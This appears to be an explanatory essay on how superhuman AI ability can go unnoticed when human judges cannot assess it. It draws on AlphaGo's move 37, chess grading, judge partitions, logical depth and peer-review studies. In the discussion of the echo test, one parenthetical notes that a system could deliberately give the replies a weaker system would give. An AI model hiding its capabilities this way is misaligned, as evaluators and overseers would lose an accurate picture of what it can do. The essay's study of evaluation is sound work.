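# Detecting superhuman ability in AI systems when people cannot judge their work

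## What it means for superhuman ability to go unnoticed

Most evaluations of what AI systems can do rely on people who already do the task well. These experts write questions and record the answers, or they read a system's work and grade it. This works while the experts know more than the system. Once a system does the task better than they do, some of its best work will differ from theirs, and an expert who mistakes the difference for an error will give correct work a lower grade. A system could therefore become the best in the world at a task without anyone finding out.

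The most familiar example of experts misreading a machine comes from Go, a board game in which two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, each trying to surround more territory than the other. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI company DeepMind, played five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles. At move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo placed a black stone on the fifth line from the edge, pressing down on a white stone from further out than players normally do. *Stonefight at the Goke Corral* (Regan, 2016), published the next day, reports that Michael Redmond, a professional of the highest rank commentating in English, thought someone had transmitted the move wrongly. Regan, a computer scientist, also took it for a beginner's move, because it seemed to let White firm up the whole right side, and territory is easiest to hold at the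 edges and corners. It felt like a mistake to many of the Go players in the room too, according to Hurley (2025) in *Where does AlphaGo go now?* In emeraldemon's forum thread *Lee Sedol vs. Google DeepMind*, one player repeated a rumour that the Chinese professional Gu Li and some colleagues had laughed at a move, probably this one.

Google put the chance of a human playing the move at 1 in 10,000. The figure came from AlphaGo, which had learned from a large database of human games how likely people are to choose each move. The figure measures how unusual a move is, and an unusual move can be good or terrible. Google gave the same figure for Lee's move 78 in the fourth game, which won him his only victory of the match.

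*AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* (Dean, 2026) reports that Lee spent more than 12 minutes on his reply to move 37. The game ran for nearly five hours. *AlphaGo Scores Another Win to Go Up 2-0 Against Lee Sedol* (American Go E-Journal, 2016) reports that AlphaGo's estimate favoured it from about the midpoint, while the professional commentators still could not tell who was ahead. Lee resigned after 211 moves, and opinion changed. When DeepMind's chief executive, Hassabis (2016), published the result in *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge*, he included Redmond's description of it as "a beautiful, innovative game". Lee said that move 37 had changed his mind about the program: "Surely, AlphaGo is creative." Hassabis (2026) later wrote in *From games to biology and beyond* that the move "proved to be decisive".

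By the end of the afternoon people knew who had won, but it is doubtful that any of them had learned to judge how good move 37 was. Human commentators had Lee ahead for several stretches after that move, while AlphaGo's evaluation reportedly showed a steady advantage late in the game. Regan noticed the difficulty at the time and asked who other than AlphaGo could now check the commentators.

There are now stronger programs to ask, and they confirm about half of the move's reputation. KataGo, an open-source Go program, would have made one other exchange of stones first and then played exactly the same move, according to AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019). KataGo's main developer gave more detail in the forum discussion *What was so great about Move 37*. A recent version of its network assigns the move a probability of about 25% before it searches ahead at all, so a choice that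 AlphaGo's model of human play rated at 1 in 10,000 is an obvious candidate to a strong engine. But the engine's evaluation of the game hardly changes over that move and the next few, Lee's reply was fine, and both players had alternatives about as good. The move was sound, then, and the professionals who took it for a blunder were wrong. It did not decide the game. (KataGo's verdict is not final either, since nobody has solved Go and a stronger program could overturn it.)

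### Better than whom

One surprising move is poor evidence of strength. The evidence that AlphaGo played better than people is that it beat them, and how much better we can infer it was depends on how strong those opponents were.

A system is *superhuman* at a stated task if it does the task better than a stated human baseline. The baseline can be the average person, the best expert or the best team, and a system can also be far better than all of them. In *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability*, Manheim uses the word only for systems far better than the top humans. Other writers use it much more loosely, so calling a system superhuman without naming the baseline tells readers very little. Most people cannot read a chest X-ray, so a program that reads one better than the average person may still be worse than every radiologist.

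AlphaGo passed the higher baselines one at a time, on dates listed in *AlphaGo*, an online archive of its games. In October 2015 it beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0, and in March 2016 it beat Lee 4–1. Regan noted that an unofficial world ranking then placed AlphaGo second, behind Ke Jie of China. Strictly speaking, AlphaGo was not shown to be better than the best expert until May 2017, when it beat Ke 3–0. In the same week it won a game against five professionals playing as a team, though a single game is weak evidence that it was better than teams. That October DeepMind described AlphaGo Zero, a successor that had beaten the version Lee faced by 100 games to none.

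Handicap games give some idea of what "far beyond" means in Go. In July 2026, KataGo played three games against Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, who received a two-stone handicap. The Yangcheng Evening News's *第三次围棋"人机大战"开打* (2026) reports the handicap and Shin's loss in the first game. He won the other two, the last by eleven and a half points, according to Kwon's *AI 넘은 申의 한 수… '인간지능' 희망을 봤다* (2026). Three games are too few to measure the gap precisely, but they suggest that a gap that looks unbridgeable in even games is worth about two stones to the best human player.

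### Having an ability and having it noticed

Detecting superhuman ability in work that people cannot judge can sound self-defeating when three different facts are treated as one. It then seems that any way of finding out that the work is better would also let people judge it.

A system has a superhuman ability if it does the task better than the baseline, whatever anyone believes. The ability is *recognisable* if some feasible test would reveal it, whether or not anyone has run that test. It is *noticed* once someone has found it and identified it as superhuman. An ability can therefore be recognisable for years and go unnoticed because nobody thought of the test, wanted to pay for it, or saw a reason to run it. The test need not rely on anyone's opinion of the work. For example, the commentators in Seoul could all see who won the game even though they could not judge move 37.

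Manheim gives a medical example of superhuman ability going unnoticed. Suppose that a program finds cancer on scans where no radiologist can see any. The hospital scores the program against the radiologists' readings, so each cancer that only the program detects counts as a false positive, and its score falls as it gets better. A year later, doctors can diagnose cancer in some of those patients. Anyone who compared the program's readings of the old scans with what happened to the patients would see that it had been right, but Manheim thinks it unlikely that anyone would check.

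Manheim concludes more generally that when systems become superhuman in most domains "we won't know it". For the scans, that is a prediction about what hospitals will do, and a hospital could prove it wrong using its own records, so the ability is recognisable even if it goes unnoticed. His argument is stronger where no feasible test exists, though this depends on what counts as feasible. A test that takes forty years, or that no ethics committee would approve, may be possible in principle but of no use to anyone who has to decide about the system now.

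### Grading chess by opinion

Manheim uses a thought experiment about chess to explain why people would keep using a test that had stopped working. It is 1970, and the best-known program, Mac Hack VI, can win some tournaments but is no match for a grandmaster. Researchers want to measure progress, so they ask grandmasters to grade whether the programs find the best move, or at least avoid blunders.

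Having grandmasters grade the moves of chess programs would have worked for decades. When a weak program and a grandmaster disagree, the grandmaster is nearly always right, so the grades would have risen as the programs improved and ranked them in roughly the correct order. Manheim says the method would suddenly have stopped working by the late 1990s, because the moves grandmasters favoured were no longer always the ones that won. A decade later, every engine was better than the best humans, and the grades would have been meaningless.

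Suppose a grandmaster picks the best move in 80 out of 100 chess positions, and a program earns a point each time it picks the same move as the grandmaster. A program that finds few good moves scores low, as it should. But a program that copies the grandmaster's every move, including the mistakes, scores 100, while a program that always picks the best move scores only 80 and so appears slightly worse than the grandmaster.

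The score sheet does not show when this began. The grandmasters would be as sure of their grades in 2005 as in 1975, and could point to thirty years of good service. Real grandmasters, shown a strange move, would probably play out the continuation, lose, and revise the grade. But in that case the loss corrects the grade, which means the researchers have started to measure results without saying so.

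Superhuman ability was never likely to go unnoticed in chess, because programs can play one another and researchers can rank them by who wins. Manheim says such contests showed that programs pulled far ahead of the best grandmasters only about a decade after Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. He adds that a grandmaster could not necessarily have told a slightly better program from a vastly better one just by playing against them. He worries about the many fields that have no such contests.

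In the experiment, the grandmasters are the *judge*, meaning the person, panel or AI model that decides how good an output is. The *ground truth* is the move that is actually best in a position. The grandmasters' recorded choices are an *answer key*. People usually make the answer key, and it can differ from the ground truth without anyone knowing where. A game between two programs is an *outcome test*, because the score depends on the result and not on anyone's opinion of the moves.

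### What people can do in a field

The severity of the problem depends on what people can do in a field at the level the system has reached. In some fields, they can produce good work themselves. For example, almost anyone can tell whether a photograph shows a dog, so almost anyone can easily spot the mistakes of a program that labels photographs.

In mathematics, people can often check proofs they could not have found themselves, which is why Manheim expects superhuman mathematical ability to be visible when it comes. A *certificate* is anything supplied with an answer that lets a weaker checker confirm it. A formal proof is a certificate, and so are the factors of a large number, which may be very hard to find but are easy to check by multiplying them together.

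A passenger in an AI-driven car cannot tell whether its thousands of small corrections are better than a good driver's, but crashes are easy to count. Manheim takes the count to show that AI-driven cars are already safer than human drivers. The count gives a *floor*, the least ability that a test result shows, but little information about the *ceiling*, the most ability that the result is compatible with. Manheim points out that these cars keep to the speed limit, so nobody knows whether they would still be safer than people at much higher speeds.

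In some cases people can do none of these things. Manheim imagines a program that recommends a treatment that would work better than anything the doctors would prescribe, but that they believe would harm the patient. The doctors would not have thought of it themselves, and it looks wrong when they check it against what they know. They refuse to give it, so they never see the result. A clinical trial could settle the question, but the people who would have to approve the trial think the treatment is dangerous.

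A field's place in this scheme can change. In 1970, chess grandmasters could produce better moves than any machine, but forty years later they could do little more than see who won. A field can also become easier to judge when someone devises a test. With the scans, a researcher could take pairs that look equally healthy to radiologists, where medical records show that one patient in each pair later developed cancer, and repeatedly ask the program which patient it was. Guessing would be right half the time. This is a *blind discrimination test*, which measures whether a system can tell apart two things that look the same to the judge, who knows which is which from another source.

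Any of these tests can err in two ways. A *miss* occurs when people fail to identify superhuman work, as when they laughed at move 37. A *false alarm* occurs when they accept ordinary or worthless work as superhuman, which is more likely when the system has a reputation for brilliance. In the fourth game against Lee, AlphaGo answered move 78 with what the commentators called a mistake, and lost. Early in the fifth game it played another odd move, move 48, which Redmond thought looked like the same sort of mistake. Hassabis, writing five days after move 37, said it "could have been a creative and effective new move". AlphaGo won the game, but that did not settle who was right about the move.

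## Why superhuman work can look wrong, random or ordinary

People can fail to recognise superhuman work, as many Go players did at move 37, without being careless or prejudiced. They may be unable to tell it from worse work, or able to do so only later or with a key they do not have. Some never look closely, because the system has just made a mistake that a child would not make.

### What the judge cannot tell apart

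*What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) describes a judge by the differences the judge can perceive. Two items that the judge might have to look at belong to the same group, or *cell*, if they look identical to the judge. The cells together form the judge's *partition*. One partition is finer than another if it separates every pair of items that the other separates, and at least one more pair.

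The main assumption is that an item affects a judge's behaviour only through how the judge perceives it. If the judge perceives an item s as P(s), the verdict is g(P(s)) for some function g. When P(s₁) = P(s₂), the two verdicts must be equal, whatever g is. Rewriting the marking criteria changes g, but the verdicts will still be equal unless the new criteria make the judge look at something new.

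This alone can explain how better work looks wrong or ordinary. In Manheim's cancer scan example, the radiologists cannot see the tumour, so they have to judge that scan by the same standard as a healthy one, and the program's correct report looks wrong to them. If they accepted either reading, a program that guesses would score the same as one that detects the tumour, and the better program would look ordinary.

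Mahran also works out what a good mark can prove, using solutions to problems as the items. Each solution has valid or flawed reasoning and a final answer. Mahran uses ten possible answers, but two are enough to show the result. With only 3 and 8 as answers, there are four items. The judge reads only the final answer, so the four items fall into two cells. In what Mahran calls the *echo test*, the judge sends each item to a system and accepts any reply that looks identical to the item. Here are the replies of three systems.

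| Item sent | What the judge sees | System that reads everything | System that reads only the answer | System that reads the reasoning but takes 8 for 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| valid, 3 | 3 | valid, 3 | valid, 3 | valid, 3 |
| flawed, 3 | 3 | flawed, 3 | valid, 3 | flawed, 3 |
| valid, 8 | 8 | valid, 8 | valid, 8 | valid, 3 (fails) |
| flawed, 8 | 8 | flawed, 8 | valid, 8 | flawed, 3 (fails) |

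The system that reads everything and the system that reads only the answer both pass all four items, and this judge cannot tell their replies apart. The system that confuses 8 with 3 fails two of the items, even though it notices flaws in the reasoning that the judge never sees.

Passing on every item shows that a system can tell apart everything the judge can tell apart, which here means telling 3 from 8. It leaves open whether the system can tell apart anything more. Mahran proves that this holds for any judge, so a pass gives a floor on what the system can discriminate and never a ceiling. No other test that the same judge could mark would establish more about it. (A system could also exploit the gap deliberately, by giving exactly the replies that a weaker system would give.)

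Setting harder problems does not help if the same judge reads only the final answers. Adding a second judge can help, but only if that judge sees something the first does not. Together, the first judge and a colleague who reads only the reasoning would tell all four items apart, and the system that reads only the answer would then fail on both flawed solutions. Judges can't tell from a pass that they need help, because a pass looks the same whether or not the judge saw enough.

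The proof assumes conditions that real judges rarely meet. Mahran's partitions are exact, so they don't allow for differences that people half-notice. The proof also assumes that the judge perceives each item separately, but two scans that look the same on different days may look different side by side. The system must always give the same reply to the same item. A system that replies at random can pass by luck, but if it cannot tell two items apart, it passes on both with a probability of at most 1/4, or at most 1/4ᵐ if the judge sends each of the two m times. The judge must also try every item, or at least both members of some pair that the system confuses, and Mahran does not estimate how many attempts finding such a pair would take.

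Being able to tell cases apart is also not enough to do a task well. A photocopier would pass the echo test on every page because it returns whatever it receives. Mahran shows that when two cases have no correct answer in common, a system must distinguish them to answer both correctly, but a system that distinguishes them may still get both wrong. The theory doesn't estimate how often judges lack the distinctions they need. It shows that more marking by the same judge cannot settle the question, which is why some tests take the right answers from another source.

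### Seeing the point later

Even a judge who can understand why a piece of work is good may need time to do so. In chess, that delay seems to be part of why people praise a move. Zaidi and Guerzhoy (2024), in *Predicting User Perception of Move Brilliance in Chess*, tried to predict which moves people would call brilliant. They took the 624 most popular collections of annotated games on Lichess, a free chess site, and found 820 moves that users had marked with two exclamation points, the usual sign for brilliance. For comparison, they used 1,637 moves marked as good and 4,518 with other non-negative annotations.

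They then ran two chess programs on each position. Leela Chess Zero learned by playing against itself and is far stronger than any person. Maia learned from human games, and the version they used plays at about the level of a decent club player. Each program examined the position several times, looking at 10 possible continuations, then 100, and so on up to 100,000. Zaidi and Guerzhoy trained a neural network on the results, including how good each move appeared at each stage and how many promising alternatives there were.

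The network distinguished brilliant moves from the others with 79% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Using only the strong program's estimates of the winning chances before and after the move gave 61%, so people were not just marking the strongest moves. The programs tended to rate brilliant moves poorly when they had examined only 10 continuations. With more search, Leela Chess Zero rated them above the other moves, while Maia's estimates stayed much lower.

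Zaidi and Guerzhoy measured the weaker program's influence by setting Maia's rating of each move to the worst possible value and leaving the stronger program's rating alone. Even with this extreme change, the network's estimate of how likely a move was to be brilliant rose by an average of only about 0.026 on a scale from 0 to 1. The result also comes from a network's predictions of what people would say, and those people were anonymous users whose taste may differ from that of experts. The evidence suggests that people are somewhat more likely to admire a good move if a weaker player would have missed it.

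If people admire a move only after first missing its point and then seeing it, they should not admire a move whose point they never see. Zaidi and Guerzhoy did not test this inference, and their data cannot show it, because a move counts as brilliant there only if somebody marked it as brilliant. A user can also praise such a move without understanding it, by adding two exclamation points after seeing that a strong program rates it highly, and would do the same if the program were wrong.

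A superhuman player might also make few moves that stand out. It could win by choosing a slightly better move than its opponent thirty times in a row, even if each looked like a move any good player might make.

### Messages that look like noise

Some work looks random because it contains nothing unnecessary. Suppose a weather station reports one of four conditions each day. Half the days are sunny, a quarter are cloudy, an eighth are rainy and an eighth are snowy, and one day's weather does not depend on the last. The simplest code gives each condition two binary digits: 00 for sun, 01 for cloud, 10 for rain and 11 for snow. Eight days of sun, cloud, sun, snow, sun, rain, cloud and sun become 0001001100100100. Someone who does not know the code could still notice that 11 of the 16 digits are zeros and guess that the sequence means something.

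A more efficient code gives the most common condition the shortest label, using 0 for sunny, 10 for cloudy, 110 for rain and 111 for snow. The same eight days now take 14 digits instead of 16: 01001110110100, with seven zeros and seven ones. The code saves digits by removing regularities that would have given the message away. In the long run, its digits have exactly the statistics of fair coin flips, so no test of the digits alone could reveal that they are about the weather.

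The mathematics comes from Claude Shannon's work in the 1940s. If a sender can transmit several messages, and message i has probability pᵢ, the average information per message is −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ. With no other constraints, this is greatest when all messages are equally likely. A stream of such messages looks completely random to anyone who does not know the language.

*The Physical Limits of Communication* (Lachmann, Newman and Moore, 1999) extended the result to light and radio waves. It showed that maximising the information a sender can transmit with a fixed amount of energy has the same form as a familiar problem in physics, maximising the entropy of a collection of photons, and so has the same solution. The most efficient transmission has the spectrum of black-body radiation, the glow that a perfect radiator gives off because it is hot, which closely approximates the light of most stars.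 A receiver who does not know the code could not distinguish the message from that glow. The message would have no pattern within any band of frequencies, because a pattern would mean that the code was not the most efficient one.

This has limits even in theory. If the sender cannot use the direction of the photons to carry information, the most efficient spectrum is that of a black body in a world with one dimension of space. An astronomer could easily tell this from an ordinary black-body spectrum. Lachmann and colleagues call their argument a thought experiment because it sets an upper limit on efficiency without showing how to reach it.

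Most work AI systems do for people is far from that limit. An essay, a diagnosis or a proof in English is full of redundancy, so a reader can correct a misprint. The result applies better to messages machines write for one another, or to data a system has compressed for its own use.

Looking random is not evidence of intelligence, because an efficient message and pure noise look the same to someone without the code. If one in a million random-looking sequences were an efficient message, the chance that a particular random-looking sequence is a message would still be only one in a million. To find out whether it is a message, an observer needs the code, or needs to see whether someone who has the code can use the sequence to do something that others cannot.

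### Measuring the work inside an object

A measure of how much work went into an object, whatever the object looks like, would help. The physicist Charles Bennett proposed one, called *logical depth*. Bennett (2012), in *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?*, explains that the usual measure of complexity, Kolmogorov complexity, does not serve this purpose. It is the length of the shortest computer program that produces the object. A sequence of coin tosses has very high Kolmogorov complexity, since the shortest program is roughly "print this sequence", but nobody would call the sequence an achievement.

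Bennett instead counts how long the program takes to run. An object has depth d with s bits of significance if every program that produces it in fewer than d steps could be shortened by at least s bits. The condition about shortening rules out programs that are fast only because they already contain the result.

A million zeros are shallow, because a short program prints them quickly. A million coin tosses are also shallow: the program that prints them is long but quick, and there is almost certainly no way to shorten it. A table of the best move in every chess position with seven pieces or fewer is probably deep. A program could print the table quickly if it contained the whole table, but one could shorten that program enormously by replacing the table with the rules of chess and an instruction to work everything out. The shorter program would then run for a very long time. (The "probably"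 is there because someone might discover a short program that is also fast.)

Nobody can compute logical depth in general. Doing so would require knowing which programs can be shortened, and therefore trying every shorter program that might do the same job. Some of these programs run forever, and because the halting problem is unsolvable, no general method can identify all of them in advance. According to Bennett, an exponential amount of effort can prove that an object is deep, but no amount can prove that it is shallow. An evaluator could therefore never use logical depth to certify that a random-looking output contains no hidden work.

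Logical depth is also an unstable measure. *On Logical Depth and the Running Time of Shortest Programs* (Antunes, Souto and Vitányi, 2013) proved that for a certain infinite series of ever longer sequences, the depth grows faster than any computable function. If the programs are allowed one extra bit of redundancy, the depth becomes computable.

The work behind an object can also be completely hidden. In an example from Bennett, a deep sequence is combined with a random one of the same length, digit by digit, writing 0 where the two agree and 1 where they differ. The result is shallow, and so is the random sequence. Someone with only one of these two shallow sequences has no trace of the work, but someone with both can recover the deep sequence. Even then, depth measures only how much computing an object needed, so a long, pointless calculation can be as deep as a useful one.

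### Judging the system by its blunders

Observers can also judge a system's work correctly but draw the wrong conclusion from it. For example, they may see that a system has miscounted the coffee mugs in a picture and conclude that it is unlikely to be the best in the world at anything.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google test made of new questions modelled on AI mistakes that people had shared widely on social media. One task is to count the mugs that have no steam rising from them. Each question had to be simple and easy for people to relate to, a leading model's failure on it had to look absurd, and at least one of five models had to get it wrong. The final test has 544 questions in 136 groups of four, each with one original question and three close variants.

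Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models, and the best five were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. They also measured how often a model answered all four questions in a group correctly four times each, which takes 16 correct answers in a row. The same five models averaged 85.8% on this measure, and the best of them, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4%. Across all 18 models, 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading an image.

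Individual raters, working without tools, also made mistakes, answering 90.8% of the original questions correctly. On a single try, the best models therefore did better than the typical rater, even though Kelly and colleagues had chosen questions that people found easy and models had failed. Nobody measured how often a person would get all 16 answers right. If the raters' mistakes were independent, the figure would be about 21%, but mistakes tend to cluster, so the true figure is probably higher.

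The types of question that people found easier also tended to be harder for models, with a correlation of −0.64 between human and model accuracy over 19 types. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. Counting objects and reading text in images were among the models' weakest areas, though people found them easy. Much of this contrast comes from how Kelly and colleagues chose the questions, so it does not describe tasks in general. But it does show that a model's failure on a question people find easy can be a poor guide to how it will do on one they find hard.

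A blunder can even be a poor guide to whether a model has the skill that the question seems to test. For each of the 12 best models, in most of the four-question groups where the model made any mistakes, it made them on only one question and answered the other three correctly every time. A model that miscounts the mugs in one picture can often count them correctly in three very similar pictures.

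In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) explain why such mistakes might mislead observers. People often imagine intelligence as a single scale, on which anyone who fails an easy task must rank below those who can do it. Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that no such scale exists, because there are too many kinds of goals and environments and no principled way to weigh them against each other. They call a pattern of abilities like our own *familiar intelligence* and AI's pattern *strange intelligence*, which can combine superhuman insight with errors that few people would make, sometimes within the same field.

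Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare these errors to optical illusions. People reliably see two equal lines as unequal, and a creature immune to the illusion might find this ridiculous, but it would be wrong to conclude that people are stupid. A bizarre failure does not by itself show that a system lacks great ability. They are equally cautious about successes, since a high score on an IQ test does not show that a system is good at much else. Their argument applies to one error or a few of the same kind. Repeated errors at the task in question still count against a system, so a program that often misses obvious tumours is bad at reading scans even if it finds many hidden ones.

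Several experiments suggest that people judge AI by human standards of difficulty. In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) asked people to predict whether ChatGPT would solve school mathematics problems. The version tested got 82% of the problems right, against 67% for the average participant, and its success did not depend on how hard people found a problem. Participants assumed that it did, and lowered their expectations more when ChatGPT failed a problem people found easy than when it failed one they found hard.

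Dreyfuss and Raux found the same pattern with a chatbot that advises parents. They showed current and expecting parents real answers that were useless because the chatbot had misunderstood the question. Some misunderstandings were ones a person might have made, and others were strange. Other parents had rated both kinds of answer as equally useless, but the strange ones reduced people's belief in the chatbot's performance by 80% more, and their trust in it by 75% more. Most of the chatbot's answers were very useful, yet parents who had seen strange ones were less likely to choose to receive a link to it afterwards (39%, compared with 49% of the others).

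The effect does not always appear. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 people ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams, with one, three or five errors. Some participants saw errors on the simplest diagrams, and others saw them on the most complex. Participants could then bid for the chance to use the tool, and earned 50 cents if it succeeded. More errors lowered the average bid, from 27 cents to 24 and then 21. Bids averaged 23 cents after errors on easy diagrams and 25 cents after errors on hard ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Errors on easy diagrams did lower people's stated expectations of AI in general, so they may affect opinions more than decisions.

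Observers also mark systems down for things that are not part of the task. In *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation*, Müller (2025) had people rate a simulated program that was supposed to detect everyone near a railway track. The ratings depended on whether a mistake was understandable, but most of all on where the people in the picture were relative to the track, even though Müller had explicitly told participants that the program could not take position into account.

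None of these experiments tested whether a blunder stops experts from recognising work better than their own. Another of Dreyfuss and Raux's studies comes closest. The AI in it solved 66% of a hard set of problems and 66% of an easy set, while people solved 23% of the hard set and 78% of the easy one. Participants chose a person or the AI for 60 problems, one at a time, and saw each result. They then decided which to use for each set. When the AI had a name and a human manner, 34% chose it for both sets. When Dreyfuss and Raux presented it as an impersonal black box, only 15% did. These participants had noticed that the AI was better than people at the hard problems, and some of them took this to mean that it was better at the easy ones too.

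## How well people recognise excellence, and how to test a panel of judges

An evaluator who suspects that a system has surpassed the human experts in its field will usually start by asking the best of those experts. The reliability of their judgement depends on the field as well as on the experts themselves.

### When expert judgement is reliable

By the early 1990s, research on decisions had found that experts make flawed and biased judgements, while research on thinking had found them better than novices at almost everything. Shanteau (1992) argued in *Competence in experts* that both were right about the people they had studied. Research on decisions had mostly covered fields concerned with human behaviour, such as clinical psychology, while research on thinking had mostly covered fields with stable subject matter, such as physics. The evidence he reviewed showed skill in livestock judges,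 astronomers, test pilots, chess masters and mathematicians, among others. Stockbrokers, psychiatrists, court judges and college admissions officers did poorly despite long experience. Nurses, physicians and auditors were good at some parts of their jobs and bad at others.

Daniel Kahneman studied errors of intuition, while Gary Klein studied people with excellent intuitions, such as fire commanders. When they set out to map their disagreements, they found few. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) concludes that an expert's intuition deserves trust under two conditions. The field must be regular enough that the signs an expert can see reliably predict what happens next, and the expert must have had long practice with quick, clear feedback. Experienced neonatal nurses could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood test came back positive.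 They had seen many such babies and soon learned which ones were ill. Someone who forecasts politics decades ahead meets neither condition. An expert's confidence does not show whether these conditions are met, because people cannot reliably tell a skilled intuition from a faulty one.

Work beyond the best in a field fails both conditions. Nobody has practised judging it, because none existed until now. The signs that experts rely on come from human work and may mislead them. Go players, for example, had good reason to distrust a stone on the fifth line, because in human games it was usually a mistake. Feedback is also scarce outside games. A reviewer of essays or research papers usually finds out only whether other reviewers agreed, and those reviewers learned from the same examples.

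Rejecting strange work can remove the feedback that would correct the judge. Kahneman and Klein repeat a story about an early twentieth-century physician who seemed to have a gift for predicting which patients on his ward would develop typhoid. He checked each hunch by feeling the patient's tongue, and because he did not wash his hands, he gave the disease to the patients he had picked. Similarly, a panel that rejects every strange proposal never sees one succeed, so its record looks perfect even if some of those rejections were mistakes.

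All this concerns intuition, but judges can also check work slowly. In other fields besides mathematics, people can recognise an answer they could not find. In one test of creativity, people look for a word that goes with dive, light and rocket. Few find it quickly, but everyone accepts "sky" on hearing it. Similarly, Kahneman and Klein say that Bobby Fischer and Garry Kasparov saw patterns other grandmasters could not find for themselves, though weaker players could see the point once someone led them through it. The conditions for good intuition therefore do not settle whether experts can recognise work that is better than their own.

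### Good work that experts passed over

Peer review offers the largest record of experts judging work at the edge of their knowledge. *Measuring the effectiveness of scientific gatekeeping* (Siler, Lee and Bero, 2014) followed 1,008 manuscripts submitted to three leading medical journals in 2003 and 2004. The journals accepted 62. Other journals eventually published most of the rest, so Siler and colleagues could count citations to those papers too. Papers that reviewers scored lower were generally cited less, as were papers that editors had rejected without review. But the three journals had rejected the 14 most cited papers, 12 of them without review.

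The rejection of all 14 papers is weak evidence that experts cannot recognise the best work, because these journals rejected nearly everything. They accepted about 8% of the manuscripts that were eventually published somewhere, and random selection at that rate would have rejected all 14 about a third of the time. If the journals had been three times as likely to accept a future top paper as an average one, they would have rejected all 14 less than 3% of the time. So they could tell better from worse across the whole range, but any special skill at spotting the very best was probably modest. Citations are also an imperfect measure of quality, and Siler and colleagues acknowledge that some of the papers may simply have belonged in specialist journals.

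Reviewers may mark down work because it is unfamiliar. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, ran an experiment within a real competition for research grants at an American medical school. They randomly assigned 15 proposals from a pool of 150 to each of 142 researchers, which produced 2,130 scores out of ten. Reviewers did not know who had written the proposals or who else was reviewing them. Boudreau and colleagues measured a proposal's novelty by how many of its pairs of keywords had never appeared together in the medical literature.

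A little novelty raised a proposal's score, but a lot lowered it. In the main statistical model, a proposal made up entirely of new pairs would score about 2.7 points lower than one with none, and the most novel fifth of proposals accounted for most of this effect. The result depends heavily on adjusting for other differences between proposals, such as topic and the applicants' publication records. Without adjustment, the penalty was about a quarter of a point, small enough to be due to chance. Nobody knew which projects would have worked, and Boudreau and colleagues say they cannot rule out that very novel proposals really are worse on average.

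Their other main finding is firmer, because it rests on the random assignment. Reviewers whose own research was closest to a proposal scored it about one point lower than those whose research was furthest from it. Boudreau and colleagues think that specialists notice more faults. If that is right, adding specialists to a panel makes it harsher as well as better informed, and when the work is superhuman, some of the faults they find will not be real. The choice of judges also had a large effect on the ranking of the 150 proposals, since using only the closest experts moved the average proposal by 32 places.

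Some work gets its due only much later. The World Economic Forum (2016) summarised research which found that highly novel papers, about 11% of the total, often attract few citations for a long time and have more impact later on. Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, looked for delayed recognition in 22 million papers. They plotted each paper's citations per year and drew a straight line from the year of publication to the year with the most citations. If cₜ is the number of citations in year t and ℓₜ is the height of the line, the paper's score is

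B = Σ (ℓₜ − cₜ) / max(1, cₜ),

where the sum runs from publication to the peak. Suppose a paper gets no citations until its tenth year and then gets 50. The line rises by 5 a year, so the gaps are 0, 5, 10 and so on up to 45, and B is 225. A paper that climbs steadily to the same peak scores 0.

The thousand highest-scoring papers in the data all scored above 317, and the highest scored 11,600. Ke and colleagues found no natural boundary between these "sleeping beauties" and other papers, because the scores form one continuous range. Karl Pearson's 1901 paper on principal component analysis, a way of summarising many measurements with a few numbers, began to be cited heavily in 2002. A 1935 paper on quantum mechanics by Albert Einstein, Boris Podolsky and Nathan Rosen began to be cited heavily in 1994, so even a famous author's work can be overlooked for decades. About 80% of the top papers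 received at least three-quarters of their citations from other disciplines.

Not all these delays were misses by experts. Citations of a 1958 recipe for graphitic oxide rose sharply in 2007, a few years after physicists had isolated graphene and wanted a way to make it in quantity. No chemist in 1958 could have foreseen that use. Statisticians had used Pearson's method for decades before 2002, often without citing him. Judging how important a piece of work will become requires a long-range forecast, the sort of judgement that Kahneman and Klein trust least. A panel is more likely to be right about a narrower question, such as whether an argument is correct or whether a method does what its inventor says.

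### Judging people more skilled than oneself

The psychologist David Dunning has studied the difficulty of recognising excellence, mostly in people who are far from the top. *Unskilled and Unaware of It* (1999), which he wrote with Justin Kruger, reports an experiment in which students took a grammar test. Some weeks later, the weakest and strongest students each marked the answers of five others. The weakest were worse at telling which of the five had done well. Seeing better answers did not make them lower their opinion of their own performance, while the strongest students raised theirs after seeing how the others had done.

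Dunning calls this the problem of the flawed evaluator. His selective review of such work, *On Identifying Human Capital* (2015), concludes that most people fail to recognise genius in others because they lack the skills to do so. Critics have argued that Dunning and Kruger's effect is a statistical artefact. *Why Do Fools Think They Are Wise?* (Patton and Dunning, 2026) replies that established methods exist to correct for this. The criticism concerns how people rate themselves, so it has less bearing on how they marked each other.

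The grammar experiment worked because Kruger and Dunning had a reliable answer key. Repeating it with the world's best experts as the weak group would require a key that did not come from those experts. Chess and Go programs can supply one, but in most fields nobody has run such an experiment, so applying the finding about mediocre judges to the best judges is an extrapolation.

### What Hardy could check

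G. H. Hardy's discovery of Srinivasa Ramanujan seems to show that a great expert can recognise exceptional ability on sight. In January 1913 Hardy, a Cambridge mathematician, received a letter from Ramanujan, an unknown clerk in Madras, containing pages of formulas with almost no proofs. By most accounts, Ramanujan had already written to two other Cambridge mathematicians without success. Hardy decided that he was a mathematician of the highest class and brought him to England.

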